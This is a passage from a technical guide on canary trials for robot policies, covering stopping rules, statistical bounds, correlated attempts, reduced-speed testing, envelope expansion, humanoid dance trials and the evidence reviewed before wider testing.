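A canary of ten attempts is a good test for common faults. It will almost certainly expose a policy that lunges in half its attempts, but it will usually miss one that lunges in 1% of them. If the second policy then places 1,000 cups in broader testing, the team should expect about ten lunges, so that testing still needs the limits and the operator, even after a canary with no lunges.

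Failure rates that look low in a trial also add up over many jobs. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework for simulating factory work, Holiday Robotics calculates that a robot with a 95 per cent success rate per job completes 20 jobs in a row only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it does so 82 per cent of the time.

A team can choose the number of attempts based on how often the fault it most wants to catch is likely to occur. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a hazard at least once, it needs 29 attempts, or about an hour and a half, if the hazard occurs in 10 per cent of attempts, and nine if it occurs in 30 per cent. Ten attempts is a sensible first trial for a policy that has never moved the arm, because gross faults are most likely at that point and each extra attempt exposes the hardware to them.

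### Which events should count towards stopping?

A stopping rule for a canary should mainly count harm rather than failures. In *EndoRSI*, a simple imitation policy for the endoscope failed in all 21 attempts, just as the "align, then advance" policy always failed, but the imitation policy never caused an emergency stop. A rule based on success rates would treat the two policies alike.

Suppose the canteen team plans ten attempts and counts emergency stops. It could halt the trial at the first stop, at the second stop in total, or when two consecutive attempts end in a stop. The table gives the chance that each rule halts the trial, again assuming independent attempts.

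| True emergency-stop rate | Halt at the first stop | Halt at the second stop | Halt at two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% | 50% |

The one-strike rule protects the hardware best, but it halts two out of five trials of a policy that needs a stop only once in 20 attempts. Some of those stops will be false alarms from a nervous operator. The rule suits a heavy arm, or any setup where a stop usually means something has already broken.

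The rule of two in a row is a poor choice for a canary. It misses half of the policies with a 30 per cent stop rate, and a policy that needed stopping on every other attempt could reach five stops without triggering it. Consecutive stops are still worth noticing, because they suggest a fault that repeats under the same conditions.

Halting at the second stop is a reasonable default. It rarely ends the trial of a policy with a 5 per cent stop rate, but it ends most trials of a policy with a 30 per cent rate, which would average three stops in ten attempts. The team can also pause at the first stop to watch the video and look for damage before deciding whether to go on. This takes a few minutes and avoids most of the disadvantage of waiting for a second stop.

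The number of stops that ends a trial has to match the trial's length. Over 100 attempts, the two-stop rule would halt a policy with a 5 per cent stop rate 96 per cent of the time. For longer tests, a limit of two stops in any ten consecutive attempts is closer to the rule's original intention, although a longer test still gives the policy more chances to trigger it.

Halting a trial early can also lose useful data. Gen1, the first network in *EndoRSI*'s later series, was stopped often enough that the two-stop rule would have halted a ten-attempt trial about 73 per cent of the time, possibly before either of the successes that the team used to train Gen2. Engineers therefore shouldn't discard a candidate just because its trial was halted. They can fix the cause and test again, but the fixed version is a new candidate, so its count of clean attempts starts at zero.

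The team also needs to decide when counting begins. Before the first round of tests on pig windpipes in *EndoRSI*, the operators checked the robot's movement twice, and both checks ended in an emergency stop. *EndoRSI* leaves these out of its results because they came before the experiment proper. That is fair for a success rate, but a harm count should include any stop that happens while the candidate is driving the robot, even before the first official attempt.

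A separate rule can save time by ending trials of policies that are harmless but rarely complete the task. After five failures and no successes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 45 per cent. If the incumbent succeeds in nine out of ten attempts, the operator may as well stop the trial and look at the logs.

### Were 16 emergency stops too many?

The "align, then advance" trial ended after 16 emergency stops in a row. To judge whether the team needed that many, it helps to turn the formula round. After n consecutive stops, the 95 per cent lower bound on the true stop rate is 0.05^(1/n):

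| Consecutive emergency stops | Lower bound on the stop rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 16 | 83% |

If a team would tolerate at most one stop in ten attempts, two stops in a row are enough to reject the policy, and three leave little doubt. The other 13 attempts could not have changed a decision about wider testing.

The later attempts had some value as research. The operator varied the sideways offset of the opening before each attempt, so the later ones showed that the lunge did not depend on one unlucky starting position. They also gave a reliable median for the time of the first lunge. The team had planned 21 attempts for each policy and says it did no power calculation to estimate beforehand how many the comparison required. *EndoRSI* does not explain why the trial ended at 16 stops and not earlier.

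The number of attempts is easier to defend because the endoscope was pushing into silicone and an operator was at the stop button. 13 extra lunges would be hard to justify on an arm that could break its own wrist. The team could have studied most of the lunge from the command log of the first few attempts, or by running the policy with the silicone model out of reach.

### When one event is enough

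Stopping after a set count works for events that a team can tolerate more than once. Other events should end the trial the first time they happen, even if the other nine attempts went well. The canteen team could write its rule as follows.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The arm drops a plastic cup or runs out of time | Record an ordinary failure and continue |
| The operator presses stop before anything has touched | Pause and review; end the trial at the second stop |
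| The arm hits the camera mount, or a part bends or breaks | End the trial |
| The arm touches a person | End the trial |
| A stop or a speed limit does not work | End the trial, even if nothing was damaged |

The last row is included because the fault is in the protection. Until someone repairs the stop, the trial lacks the limits under which the team agreed to run it, so the candidate's behaviour doesn't matter.

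No canary can show that severe events are rare enough. A team would need 2,995 clean attempts, or about 150 hours, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the arm would injure someone in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, and even that rate would be far too high for a canteen. The speed limit, the force limit and the line on the floor therefore have to prevent severe events. A single severe event is enough evidence that those measures have failed.

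Published success rates often don't distinguish severe failures from mild ones. *RoboSnap* (2026), which tests policies on a real Franka arm, counts an attempt as a failure if the operators abort it for unsafe motion or a severe collision, or if the policy runs out of time. This is sound for calculating a success rate, but a team deciding whether to continue a trial needs separate counts of timeouts and collisions.

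### When ten attempts count as fewer

All the figures so far assume that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next. GS and colleagues can ensure this in a simulator by starting every attempt from a new random state with new random noise. A real arm usually makes its ten attempts in one afternoon, with the same cup, operator, light and slowly warming motors, so the outcomes may not be independent.

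Suppose the candidate always fails when the cup is in one fifth of the table and always succeeds elsewhere, so its true failure rate is 20 per cent. If the operator picks one place at random and uses it for all ten attempts, the candidate has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding every time, because the last nine attempts only repeat the first result. With five random places used twice each, the chance is 33 per cent. With ten random places, it falls to 11 per cent, which matches the formula for independent attempts.

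This is close to what happens on real robots. In *RegHarness* (2026), a language model wrote programs to control a Kinova arm, and success depended strongly on where the objects started. *FAR* (2026), a study of robots that retry after failing, varied the starting positions over 20 attempts and used the same set for every method. A canary team can do the same with its written list of cup positions, and should spread them over the whole area where the arm will work.

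Other shared conditions are harder to vary. *EndoRSI* treats each of its six pig windpipes as one independent unit and the seven attempts per policy in each windpipe as repetitions. In the first three windpipes, the final policy succeeded in all 21 attempts. The upper bound on its failure rate is 13 per cent if those attempts are counted as independent, but 63 per cent if they are counted as three successes, one per windpipe.

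In three new windpipes, the same policy failed in 5 of 21 attempts (24 per cent). With so few attempts, chance could explain a failure rate that far above 13 per cent, and in the second round the team also changed the order of testing and gave all the learned policies the same instruction. Even so, anyone who had relied on the lower bound would have been too confident. For the canteen, a new type of cup might be the equivalent of a new windpipe.

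A rough correction is to divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts in a group that shares its conditions and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten attempts in one session and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the ten attempts provide about as much evidence as three or four independent ones. A team seldom knows r before a first trial, so the formula is mainly useful as a warning against treating attempts made under shared conditions as independent.

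One job can also affect the next. Holiday Robotics points out that factory work rarely starts from a clean reset, because each job starts with the scene the last one left. If the canteen arm sets its third cup down slightly crooked, the fourth has less room. Clearing the tray after each attempt makes the attempts more independent, but it removes a problem the arm will meet in use. A canary test can start each attempt with a clear tray and leave full trays for broader testing.

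Motors warm up as they work, and the friction in their gears changes with temperature. Pauses let the motors cool and the operator rest. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands, reports that the AutoEval project ran about 850 attempts on small arms in 24 hours, with three interventions and regular pauses for cooling. Those pauses keep conditions similar from one attempt to the next, which helps in measuring a success rate.

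A canary test is weaker if its attempts are too similar. If the arm will work through a two-hour lunch service, a trial that always starts with the arm cool can't reveal a grip that slips when the motors are hot. The team could make five attempts from cold, warm the motors by running the arm through a pre-set movement for half an hour, and then make the other five. Splitting the attempts between morning and afternoon would also vary the light. This takes more of the day but needs no extra attempts with the candidate.

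### How many attempts have hardware teams made?

Recent studies on real robots mostly use between 10 and 50 attempts per task, though their purposes differ. Besides *RegHarness*, *RoboSnap* and *FAR*, they include *F4R* (2026), on robots that learn from their failures; *JEPA Policy* (2026), on a new imitation learning method; and *SOLE-R1* (2026), in which a model uses video to score a robot's progress as the robot learns. *Foresight* (2026) tests a failure detector, and *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot that requests retraining while it works.

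| Study | Attempts on the real robot | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *SOLE-R1* | Typically 10 per check | Track a policy while it learns |
| *JEPA Policy* | 10 at each of three stages of training | Compare training methods |
| *RegHarness* | 15 per task | Check that the method works at all |
| *FAR* | 20 per method and task, up to three tries each | Compare ways of retrying |
| *F4R* | 20 per task in familiar conditions, 20 in changed ones | Measure success, with a scorer who doesn't know the method |
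| *EndoRSI* | 21 per policy | Develop and compare policies |
| *RoboSnap* | Three batches of 10 per setting | Measure success and how much it varies |
| *Foresight* | 40 to 44 per task | Collect successes and failures for the detector |
| *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* | 50 while learning and 20 in a final test, per task | Decide on updates, then measure the result |

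None of these studies chose its number of attempts to limit harm, so the table does not show how long a canary trial should be. A study of failure detection, for instance, needs many failures. The policies in *Foresight* succeeded in 8 to 65 per cent of attempts, which suited that study but would have ended most canary trials early.

The definition of success also varies between studies. In *SOLE-R1*, a policy succeeds if it meets the goal at any moment during the attempt. *F4R* and *RoboSnap* require the result to be stable at the end. A cup that stands upright on the tray for a second and then topples would pass the looser test, so ten successes in ten attempts is a stronger result under the stricter one.

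The verification step in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators* comes closest to a canary test. After retraining its policy, the robot tried the new version before adopting it. The experimenters shortened the decision period to ten attempts because each task allowed only 50 attempts for learning. In one task, the new policy failed several of its evaluation attempts, and the system went back to the previous one. Success in the final test was 40 per cent, the same as for a robot that had never retrained, so trying the update had done little harm. However, the verification step was meant to protect the success rate, and a trial that protects the arm would also need a rule about emergency stops.

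Researchers in the field normally make only a small number of attempts. Abuelsamen examined 113 papers on dexterous manipulation, 89 of which report a real-robot experiment. Among the 39 that state a number of attempts for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Another 19 real-robot papers give no number at all, so readers cannot check their percentages.

Abuelsamen calculates that a team needs about 100 attempts to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points either way. With five successes in ten attempts, the same method gives a range of 24 to 76 per cent. A Toyota Research Institute group he cites makes 50 attempts on hardware for each policy, task and condition, and warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Abuelsamen has not run his own protocol, but he estimates that comparing two policies on three tasks would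 take 942 attempts, or about 16 hours at a minute each. That much testing is reasonable for a published claim about success rates, but ten attempts, or even two, can show that a new policy lunges.

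## Does a pass at reduced speed and force carry over to full operation?

If the canteen arm places ten cups at a quarter of its normal speed, its engineers learn that it can find a cup, grip it and reach the tray. They learn much less about the forces and timing at full speed, so a clean slow trial is a good reason to try a slightly faster one rather than go straight to full speed.

### What slowing a motion changes

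Suppose the arm follows the same path but takes four times as long. Every velocity falls to a quarter and every acceleration to a sixteenth. At a fraction *s* of the original speed, the torque needed to accelerate the arm's mass is proportional to *s*². The torque needed to counter gravity stays the same. Gear friction usually has one part that is roughly constant and another that grows with speed. The torques for one joint might be as follows, in newton-metres.

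| Source of the torque | Full speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 8 | 8 |
| Inertia | 4 | 0.25 |
| Constant friction | 2 | 2 |
| Speed-dependent friction | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 15 | 10.5 |

A slow trial is a fair test of whether the motors can hold the arm up, but a very weak test of anything that depends on inertia. Very slow motion can also make the arm jerk, because the gears may stick and slip.

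Inertia affects the cup too. Suppose the candidate squeezes the 3 N cup with 4 N, which lets the gripper pads described earlier hold up to 3.2 N. If the arm accelerates upward at 3 metres per second squared at full speed, the pads have to hold about 3.9 N and the cup slips. At quarter speed they have to hold only 3.06 N, so the candidate could place all ten cups in the canary and drop all ten at full speed.

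Slowing the arm does not slow its surroundings. A cup that slips from the gripper falls 5 cm in the first tenth of a second at any arm speed. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that scans products on a moving production line. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations was already too slow to keep up, and a speed cap would have put it further behind. Engineers can slow a conveyor by the same factor as the arm, but not a falling cup or a colleague's hand.

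Slowing the robot also changes the policy's sensor input. Some policies use several recent camera images, from which they can infer speed. Eight images at 30 per second span about a quarter of a second. In that time, a gripper moving at 0.4 m/s travels 9 cm, but only about 2 cm at quarter speed. The demonstrations may contain such small movements only where the demonstrator was hesitating or waiting. A policy like the one in Cowling's tests, which had learned from idle recordings to stay still, might stop altogether.

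The gap between the arm's commanded and actual positions also changes with speed. Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAIL* that people often record demonstrations through a soft controller, so the arm trails its target. If it trails by a tenth of a second, the gap is 4 cm at 0.4 m/s and 1 cm at quarter speed. At quarter speed, a policy that learned to aim 4 cm ahead will put the gripper in slightly the wrong place. To reduce this error, they train the policy to predict the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations rather than those the operator commanded.

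### Slowing the whole motion or clipping its fastest commands

Time scaling slows every part of a motion by the same factor, while a clip shortens only the commands above a limit. Suppose the policy plans to reach a cup 120 mm away in steps of 10, 30, 40, 30 and 10 mm, and then close the gripper. A clip at 20 mm per step shortens these to 10, 20, 20, 20 and 10 mm, so the gripper closes 40 mm short of the cup. Time scaling to half speed splits each step into two equal steps, so no step exceeds 20 mm and the gripper still closes at the cup.

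A policy that checks a new camera image after every step could correct the shortfall from a clipped action. But if it carries out several planned steps (an action chunk) before checking again, clipping can make a grasp fail even when the plan was good.

A clip leaves slow, careful movements at the speed the policy learned. It is sensible to slow the whole plan and also set a clip slightly above the expected top speed, because slowing the plan doesn't set a maximum. The clip should then rarely act, and when it does, the engineers have a reason to check the log.

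### How success rates change with speed

Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSpeed*, measured the effect of slowing down a real robot. They trained a separate policy for each of four tasks, from 50 demonstrations each. The robot had to put a peach on a plate, drop a tennis ball into a can, stack two cubes and pour almonds from one cup into another. They then ran the unchanged policies at several speeds, with 20 attempts per task at each speed.

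The simple method split each planned movement into smaller ones, as in the time-scaling example. An adaptive method applied the full slowdown to straight movements and a smaller one to turning movements.

| Requested speed | Success with simple slowing | Actual speed | Success with adaptive slowing | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 93.8% | 1× | not applied | not applied |
| 0.5× | 82.5% | 0.57× | 96.2% | 0.68× |
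| 0.3× | 66.2% | 0.37× | 93.8% | 0.47× |
| 0.2× | 55.0% | 0.25× | 90.0% | 0.40× |

When simply slowed to 0.2× speed, the robot still followed the same planned path before each new observation, but it failed almost half the time. Successes on the peach task fell from 20 in 20 attempts to 4, while those on cube stacking fell only from 18 to 15. A team that ran its canary test this way could easily reject a good policy.

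Robotics Center's advice to lower the speed cap if the arm moves badly could therefore make matters worse. The comparison is rough because Robotics Center sets its caps as percentages of the arm's maximum speed, so a cap may not slow the policy at all if the demonstrator moved slowly.

Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to camera images and joint readings unlike those in training. Their adaptive method measures the sharpest change of direction within each planned chunk and returns the steps towards their original length as that change grows. With the published settings, a turn of 10 degrees between two steps cancels about half of the adjustable slowdown. The method keeps success high, but the sharpest turns in their demonstrations came during grasping and placing. It is therefore a poor way to enforce a canary's speed cap, because the arm would run closest to its normal speed just as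 it was about to touch something.

Slowing a robot down can lower success on some tasks and raise it on others. Across ten simulated tasks, Hu and colleagues found that average success fell from 89 per cent to 84 per cent at half speed and 74 per cent at 0.3× speed. But at half speed, success rose from 90 to 100 per cent for putting a frying pan on a shelf and from 64 to 82 per cent for putting a red mug on a plate.

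A developer can also train a policy to run slowly on request. *TempoVLA* (2026) splits or merges the actions in recorded demonstrations to create slow and fast versions, then gives the policy the requested speed as an input. This should bring slow motion closer to the policy's training data. A canary would still need an independent limit, because a faulty policy could exceed the requested speed.

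The two best-known studies from 2025 tested only faster motion. In 11 simulated tasks, Guo and colleagues sped up ACT, a widely used kind of policy, by skipping every other planned action. Average success fell from 77 to 69 per cent. When they retrained ACT on sped-up demonstrations, success rose to 82 per cent even though the robot moved faster still. The mismatch between training and execution speed probably caused much of the first drop, although the retrained policy also had fewer decisions to make per attempt and its training demonstrations kept the delicate parts slower.

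Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues found that how much success drops when a policy runs faster depends strongly on the task. When they sped up a policy in simulation without other changes, success fell from 83 to 55 per cent at a precise task called Square, but only from 100 to 98 per cent at stacking. They also compared two ways of running fast on real arms, using seven tasks with ten attempts per task and method. That comparison did not include the original speed, so it cannot show how much the extra speed reduced success on hardware.

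Full speed is often the speed of the demonstrations, so running a canary more slowly moves the sensor readings away from what the policy learned. This tends to make the slow trial look worse than full operation. Inertial forces are also smaller in the slow trial, which tends to make it look better. The two effects can partly cancel out, and engineers cannot determine the size of either from the success rate alone.

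### A perfect score at half the final speed

The clearest example of a slow pass that did not carry over is a simulation in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026). A robot had to pick up a small parcel, turn it and insert it into a receptacle with 10 mm of clearance on each side. A scripted controller supplied the demonstrations, at half to double the normal speed. The learned policy, an ACT network, received the speed as an input. Only the stages after the pickup ran faster or slower.

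| Speed after pick-up | Scripted controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 100 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| 1× | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 1.5× | 99 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| 2× | 84 of 100 | 53 of 100 |

For a factory that needed the 2× speed, a trial at 1× would have been a canary test at half speed. The learned policy would have succeeded in every attempt of that trial and then failed in almost half its attempts at 2×, even though its training had covered the faster speed. Most of the failures were misaligned insertions.

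A slow trial can also underrate a policy. Enwerem and colleagues trained a version on only 50 demonstrations, and it succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts at normal speed and 46 per cent at double speed. The experiment covers one simulated task, so the exact rates would not transfer to another robot. It still shows that a policy doesn't always do at least as well when it moves slowly, and that a perfect score at low speed may not hold at higher speed.

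### False passes and false failures

A false pass occurs when a candidate passes the canary but is unsafe or incapable at full operation. The limiter may have hidden a dangerous command, or the fault may appear only at speed. A false failure occurs when a good candidate fails because the cap prevents it from reaching the force or momentum the task needs, or because the policy performs poorly when its motion is slowed.

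To tell these cases apart, engineers should log the command the policy requested, the command that left the limiter, and the arm's measured movement. Suppose the candidate policy requests 1.2 m/s towards the tray and the limiter allows 0.15 m/s. The cup lands gently and the video shows no problem. Only the log of the requested command shows that the arm would have hit the tray hard without the limiter.

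| Outcome | Did the limiter change a command? | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No | A real pass at this speed | Try the next speed |
| Success | Yes | Possible false pass | Check the size and timing of the requests |
| Failure | No | A policy fault, or trouble with slow motion | Run the incumbent at the same speed |
| Failure | Yes | Possible false failure | Check whether the task needs more than the cap allows |

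The first limited command in an attempt deserves the most attention. After the limiter has acted, the arm is not where the policy's command would have put it, so the policy may request a larger movement to catch up. Later requests can therefore look violent because of the cap. *EndoRSI*'s limit on the rate of change could also hide a fault. If a later policy had requested the same sudden jump, the robot would have pushed forward gradually, and the operator might not have noticed.

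Some faults don't involve excessive commands, so they won't appear in the log. In the parcel simulation at double speed, the learned policy's fastest arm joint stayed below 12 per cent of its speed limit in about nine attempts out of ten. A limiter set at half the joint speed limit would have recorded almost nothing, although 47 attempts failed. Delays can also go unnoticed in a slow trial. If the camera and network take a tenth of a second, the arm moves 1.5 cm in that time at 0.15 m/s, but 10 cm at 1 m/s. At high speed, Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues also saw the robot pause because it had used up its planned actions before the network had produced new ones.

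Force limits cause false failures when a task needs more force than the cap allows, such as pushing a latch that needs 15 N under a 10 N cap. The log would show the commanded force at the cap while the latch stays still. Speed limits can cause false failures in tasks that need momentum. Jump height depends on the square of take-off speed, so a robot that leaves the ground at half its usual speed jumps only a quarter as high, and a jumping policy can fail a slow canary even if it has no fault.

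Running the incumbent under the same cap is a good way to check whether the cap caused a candidate's failure. If the incumbent works at full speed but also fails under the cap, the cap is probably the cause. If the incumbent succeeds under the cap, the candidate has a problem that the incumbent does not. In the parcel simulation, the scripted controller served as this comparison. It completed every attempt at half speed, so the learned policy's 16 failures at that speed did not mean that the slow task was impossible. A team without an incumbent can use a scripted motion or have a person steer the arm under the same limits.

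### How the limits are raised

Test pilots have long used a method called envelope expansion. They first fly a new aircraft at moderate speeds and altitudes, then extend one condition in small steps. Engineers compare the measurements from each step with their predictions before approving the next. Success at one step is not enough for approval, because a wing that survives one speed can begin to shake itself apart at a slightly higher one. So at each speed, engineers measure how quickly vibrations in the wings die out.

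A robot team can widen a canary in the same way:

1. Choose one limit to raise, and keep the others fixed.
2. Raise it by a small, planned amount.
3. Repeat the attempts from the same starting positions.
4. Compare the requested commands, contact forces and position errors with those from the previous step.
5. If a fault appears, return to the last good step and find the cause.

If the team raises speed and force together and a cup breaks, they won't know which change caused it. Some limits may never need to rise. For example, the canteen gripper's 10 N limit protects the cup, and the arm does not need more force than that at full speed.

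If the canteen arm works at 1 m/s, its speed cap could rise through 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 m/s. Inertial torques at these speeds are about 2, 6, 12, 25, 49 and 100 per cent of their full value. The last steps need the most care, because moving from 0.5 to 1 m/s quadruples the inertial torque. The stopping distance also grows with each step, so the team has to move the floor line and recheck the clearance around the camera mount.

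Ten attempts at each of the six speeds would take about three hours. The team couldn't pool all 60 results to claim a lower failure rate at full speed, because only the last ten attempts would run at that speed. Even if all ten succeeded, the upper bound on the full-speed failure rate would be 26 per cent. The slower attempts catch faults at speeds where an accident would do less damage.

After a repair to the arm, such as new gripper pads, the team can usually resume at the last step the robot passed. A retrained policy should start again at 0.15 m/s.

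Measuring the margin can give warning before the success rate falls. In the simulation, the parcel had to end up within 10 degrees of upright. The table gives the scripted controller's median angular error just before insertion.

| Speed after pick-up | Median angular error | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 2.8° | 100 |
| 1× | 2.2° | 100 |
| 1.5× | 4.7° | 99 |
| 2× | 7.6° | 84 |
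| 2.25× | 8.9° | 80 |
| 2.5× | 10.3° | 29 |

At 1.5×, the success rate had hardly changed, but the error had more than doubled. Extrapolating linearly from 1× and 1.5× gives an error of 9.7 degrees at 2.5×, which is almost at the tolerance and close to the actual 10.3. A team tracking the error would therefore have started raising the speed more slowly at 1.5×. But the error fell slightly between 0.5× and 1×, so a team extrapolating from those two speeds would have expected no trouble. This is a good reason to keep the steps small all the way to full speed.

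### Robots that can't simply be slowed or switched off

A robot arm mounted on a table can hold its position at any speed, but a humanoid on one leg falls unless it keeps correcting its balance. In a simple model with the centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor, an uncorrected lean of 1 degree grows to about 3 degrees in half a second and 21 degrees in a second. A dance step that keeps the robot on one leg for half a second takes a full second at half speed, which doubles the time in which it can lose its balance.

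Reducing force can be dangerous too, because the legs need enough torque and stiffness to keep the body upright, and cutting the power removes both. A 35 kg humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.7 m has about 240 joules of potential energy to lose in a fall, compared with the 2 joules of kinetic energy that the canteen arm carried at 0.60 m/s. A speed cap does not remove that potential energy, because it comes from the robot's height. Backup policies such as those in VAPS can soften a fall, but they need powered motors.

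A first trial of such a robot therefore needs other limits, such as an overhead rope or crane, a short routine, smaller movements and a clear floor.

### The humanoid dance trials

*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes how a team at the Japanese company Arithmer taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to perform Awa Odori, a festival dance. The team extracted the motion from an ordinary video and trained policies to reproduce it in simulation. Balancing is hard during the 43-second routine because the robot keeps its arms overhead and repeatedly stands on one leg.

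Each new version had one intended change. The robot made its first run under a crane and could move to the open floor only after a clean run there. The team ran no trials with the battery below 30 to 40 per cent and logged the robot's motion 100 times a second. Shehata does not call the crane rule a canary, but it has the same purpose, since whether the robot may attempt a riskier trial depends on the result of a protected one.

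| Version | Main change | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | First trained policy | At least three trials, all ending in early falls |
| v2 | Corrected random variation in simulation | Two full runs on a foam mat, with someone steadying the robot |
| v3 | Simulated drift in the robot's estimate of its position | 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope |
| v5 | Smaller leg movements, with the robot dancing on the spot | Three full runs without a rope, but a fall at the abrupt ending |
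| v6 | A new ending in which the robot stands still | A full run, then an automatic switch to a walking policy |
| v10 | A much longer routine | 9.7 minutes without a rope |

In simulation, v1 completed 98.3 per cent of its 10-second attempts, but the physical robot fell after roughly 10 seconds. The short length of the simulated attempts does not explain the falls. If 10-second stretches were independent, that success rate would still give about a 93 per cent chance of completing 43 seconds.

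Passing in one physical condition did not guarantee passing in another. v6 completed its routine on a hard floor but fell on foam. It also became visibly less stable with heavier hands, which its training had not included. v10 never fell during a 9.7-minute performance, but it drifted about 1.5 metres backwards, which could take it off a small stage.

In these trials, too little force also caused a fall. To start the dance without a crane, the team had to switch from the manufacturer's controller to its own, and the switch left the motors without torque for 45 to 141 milliseconds. In one early design, the team's controller then held the ankles at their ordinary walking stiffness, and the robot slowly collapsed. The final design caught the robot with much stiffer ankles and then softened them over three seconds. The team kept a slack safety line on the robot for the first of these runs.

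A slack rope is better than a tight one for judging balance, because a rope that carries some of the robot's weight can create a false pass, much as a limiter can. A force sensor on the rope would record any load, which the team could treat as an intervention.

The sequence makes a good case for protected first runs and small changes, but it is weak evidence of how much each change helped. Shehata acknowledges that the floor, operator and session varied between versions, and claims only "qualitative transitions", not measured effect sizes. Between v2 and v3, for example, the training changed, but the tests also moved from foam and steadying hands to a hard floor. The published settings also show that v4 both reduced the dancer's movements and removed the simulated drift introduced in v3, so what was intended as a single change sometimes involved more than one.

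The trial counts are small and not always consistent. Several versions have only one confirmed trial. The count for v5 lists no falls, but the description of its runs mentions a fall at the end, when someone caught the robot. The table of versions mentions a crane-protected test only for v7, so readers can't tell how many faults the protected runs caught.

### The planned safety standard and the 2026 mishaps

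ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that the category includes two-legged and four-legged robots and others that may fall when they lose power. The committee chose this definition because the industry could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade group A3, said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved. The project won formal approval in May 2025, and publication is planned for about May 2028.

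A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes two public incidents in 2026, in which one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. The report doesn't explain what caused either incident, so it doesn't show whether a canary test would have prevented them. Both still illustrate a risk that a clean run on an empty floor doesn't test, which is that people can enter the space where a robot swings its legs.

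An emergency stop is also less reassuring in a crowded restaurant, because cutting power can make a legged robot fall. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warned that a falling humanoid could crush a person, and some weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). Neura Robotics said its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance, then collapses onto itself if it can't. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on heavy wheeled bases, and Agility's humanoids at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. For a new policy on a legged robot, the cage is the easiest of these measures to add, and it protects people even if the policy and the stop both fail.

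## What evidence is reviewed before testing is widened?

After the canteen arm has made its ten attempts, someone has to decide whether it may make hundreds more under wider limits. The number of successes is not enough to decide this. If nine attempts succeeded, the one failure could be a cup that tipped over, or the operator stopping the arm as it moved toward the camera mount.

The team therefore needs a review file, which should contain at least these items:

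| Item | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact configuration tested | The result applies only to that combination of policy, settings and hardware |
| Every attempt, including aborted ones | Leaving out aborted attempts inflates the success rate |
| Interventions and near misses | In these attempts, a person or luck may have prevented harm |
| Measured speed and force beside their limits | The reviewer can check that the limits held, and by what margin |
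| How often the limiter acted, when and by how much | A pass may depend on the limiter |
| Starting states covered | The trial gives no evidence about the others |
| Faults found and fixed | A fix partway through may have created a new candidate |
| A tested way back to the incumbent | Wider testing may go wrong |

Most of the evidence can come from the robot's logs. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of how to govern robots and other physical AI systems, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose recording seven fields for every event that affects safety: the time, the sensor observation, the estimated state of the scene, the policy's proposed action, the action after safety filtering, the control mode and the exact configuration. Before release, a team checks that every field is present and unaltered in a sample of critical events. It also rehearses an investigation by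 tracing one event from the camera image to the motor command within a set time. If a record is missing or the rehearsal fails, Yang and colleagues would refuse the release even if the success rate is unchanged. This is strict, but complying takes little work when there are only ten attempts.

They also recommend recording how far each result was from its limit, as well as whether it passed. In one of their examples, the duration of the slowest control cycles rises from 60 to 88 milliseconds, against a deadline of 100. The robot passes both times, but its margin shrinks from 40 milliseconds to 12.

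### Attempts that a person or the limiter rescued

Yang and colleagues use a range to allow for the unknown outcome of any attempt that someone stopped. If *n* is the number of attempts, *k* the number that ended in known harm and *m* the number that an intervention cut short, the share of harmful attempts in the trial lies between

k/n and (k + m)/n

If one of ten placements was stopped and none caused known harm, the harm rate in those ten is between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on whether the stopped placement would have caused harm. This range describes only those ten attempts, so it does not replace a confidence bound on the true rate.

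Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, warn that a policy can look safe on its own if the record leaves out the times people intervened. They add that a team can reduce interventions by making its alarms less sensitive, which may hide declining safety. The file should therefore include the alarm settings as well as the number of interventions.

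The limiter can conceal problems in the same way. Suppose two candidates each place all ten cups, but the limiter shortens 2 in every 1,000 commands from the first and 300 in every 1,000 from the second. The second candidate passed partly because of the limiter. Its result is fair evidence of how the policy and limiter work together, and may justify more attempts under the same limit, but it is a poor reason to raise the limit because the policy would then get less help from the limiter.

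### The release manifest

*Physical AI* uses the term "release manifest" for the list of everything that has to match when a team installs a new policy. Its example is a fleet of robots that open the caps of laboratory vials. The manifest identifies:

- the model weights and the preprocessing of the sensor data
- the units and scaling of the actions
- the controller code and its gains, which determine how strongly the motors correct an error
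- the firmware in the motor drives and the hardware revisions the release supports

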